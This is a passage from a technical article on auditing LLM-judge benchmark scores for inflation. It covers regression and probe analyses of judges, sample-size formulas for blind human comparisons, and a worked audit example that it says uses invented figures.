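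Several different constitutions can fit the same choices, so the method can't show which rule the evaluator used. For example, a judge that rewards length and a judge that rewards examples will often make the same choices. A rule's effect on the score also depends on how often it applies. In AlpacaEval's data, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the relevant votes but applied to only 12% of the pairs, so its strength was about 0.06, too small to account for a large rise.

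Both methods rely on a language model to recognize the traits. That is reasonable for bold text but less so for correctness, because the model may mistake a confident answer for a correct one. The researchers checked the toolkit's labels against human labels, but two of the researchers made those human labels themselves.

### Examining the judge

If a judge's instructions list what it should reward, an auditor can check whether its verdicts follow that list. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, did this for Arena-Hard with the five criteria from *Style Outweighs Substance*, such as correctness and style. A regression predicts the judge's overall verdict *o* from its criterion scores *f*:

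$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The variation that neither version could predict came from outside the rubric or from noise. It was 26% of the total variation for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B it was 52% with reasoning and about 60% without, and for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without.

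A large unexplained share suggests that the judge has hidden tastes but doesn't prove it. The fit is also weakened by replies from which the researchers couldn't extract a verdict, because they counted these as no preference. A small share doesn't rule out hidden tastes, since a judge might choose a winner because of its layout and then give that answer high marks on every criterion, and the regression would fit perfectly. The models' rankings on most of the criteria correlated above 0.93, which is some sign of this.

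These rankings are nearly identical even though the criteria barely explain the verdicts, probably because a ranking averages hundreds of verdicts, which removes much of the noise in each. Feuer and colleagues warn that Arena-Hard's final scores therefore look far more certain than the judgments behind them. For an audit, a change in how much the criteria explain is more informative than the level. If they explain most of the verdicts on a model's old answers but far fewer of those on its new ones, the judge is probably responding to something new that the rubric doesn't mention.

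In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a judge's internal activations (the numbers its network computes to reach a verdict) to predict which answer people prefer. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better, the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, while predictions from probes trained on the same judges matched them 84.6% of the time.

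Much of this result could be an artifact of the test, because length alone predicts 79.9% of the labels there. With the influence of length, position and other surface features removed, the probes still agreed with the labels 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' networks therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. Editing the judges' activations to remove their length bias did not make their verdicts agree with people any better, so correcting a known bias doesn't necessarily recover that information.

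Probes helped much less on ordinary chat answers. On Chatbot Arena votes, they agreed with people 63.1% of the time, against 61.6% for verdicts averaged over both answer orders. Probes did not help at all on two sets where judges rated single answers against a rubric. Across eight benchmarks, probes improved more on a judge's raw verdict where length alone better predicted the human labels (a rank correlation of 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone predicts about 75% or more of the labels.

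The method requires human labels for similar answers and access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. Someone who already has human votes on the tuned answers can calculate the unmatched gain directly. A probe would then mainly help extend a few hundred votes to thousands of answers, or find verdicts worth rechecking.

### Blind human comparison

The most direct test is to have people rate the same answers that the judge scored. In the simplest version, people and the judge each compare every new answer with the old model's answer to the same question. The unmatched gain is then the new model's win rate according to the judge minus its win rate according to people.

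The auditor should draw the questions at random, hide which model wrote each answer, and randomize the order. The raters should not be the people who tuned the model. For a fixed number of votes, one vote on each of many questions gives a more precise win rate than several votes on fewer questions. A second vote on some questions is still useful because it shows how much the raters agree.

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the true human win rate is *p*, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The required number is

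$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For a win rate of 60%, this gives 194, so about 200 comparisons can detect a 10-point difference from 50%. For 55%, it gives 782, so detecting half that difference takes about 800 comparisons, roughly four times as many.

This tests whether people prefer the new answers, but inflation is a gap between people and the judge. If the two disagree on a share *d* of the comparisons and their win rates differ by *g*, detecting the gap takes

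$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}}{g}\right)^2$$

If there is disagreement on 40% of comparisons, detecting a 10-point gap requires about 310 comparisons, and detecting a 15-point gap requires about 140. These totals are for all question types combined. A sample of 200 split evenly across eight categories has 25 comparisons in each, too few to show that the inflation is confined to one category, such as mathematics.

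People also miss errors, especially in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues found. A human vote therefore can't replace a check of the facts.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer tunes a chatbot and compares it with its previous version on 800 questions. The chatbot's win rate, as scored by the judge, rises from 50% to 65%. The table gives invented results for two possible explanations for the increase.

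| Test | If the gain is mostly inflation | If the gain is mostly real |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate after rewriting the new answers in the old style | 53% | 63% |
| Win rate with a held-out judge | 54% | 64% |
| Strength of verbosity | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Strength of correctness | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Share of verdict variation that the rubric explains, old and new answers | 70%, then 45% | 70%, then 69% |
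| People's win rate on 200 of the questions | 52% | 63% |

Start with the inflated case. In the 200 comparisons, the judge chose the new answer 130 times and people chose it 104 times. Suppose they disagreed on 80 comparisons. The judge alone preferred the new answer in 53 of these, and people alone in 27. The unmatched gain is 26 out of 200, or 13 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40-0.13^2}{200}} \approx 0.044$$

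The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 22 points, so the judge's score is almost certainly inflated, but the exact amount is uncertain.

When the gain is real, people choose the new answer 126 times out of 200. This is a win rate of 63%, with an interval from 56% to 70%, so people clearly prefer the new model. The unmatched gain is 2 points, but with the same amount of disagreement its interval runs from -7 to 11, so some inflation is still possible. Using all 800 questions would halve the width of the interval.

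Many real audits would probably fall in between. If people's win rate were 57%, about half the judge's 15-point rise would be deserved. The interval for the other 8 points would run from -1 to 17, which includes zero and so doesn't establish inflation. With 800 comparisons, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 12 points, which would be enough to establish it.

The tests can also contradict each other. Suppose the new answers' win rate with the judge falls to 53% after the rewrite, but people give the unrewritten versions a 63% win rate. The gain came from style, but people like the style too, so their preference matches most of the gain. If instead the win rate is 64% with the held-out judge and 52% with people, a preference shared by the two judges probably explains the gap. In both cases, the human votes are better evidence of what people want than the cheaper test.

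Before calling the 13 points inflation, the developer should check the facts in the 80 comparisons where the judge and people disagreed. Only the judge preferred the new model's answer in 53 of these, and only people preferred it in the other 27. Suppose the voters missed a serious error in the old answer in 30 of the 53, and in the new answer in 4 of the 27. Correcting those votes would raise the new model's total from 104 to 130, the same as the judge's. People would still have preferred the new answers only 52% of the time, but the judge would have been right about how often they were better. Errors that both the judge and the voters missed could favor either model, so the developer should also check some of the comparisons on which they agreed.
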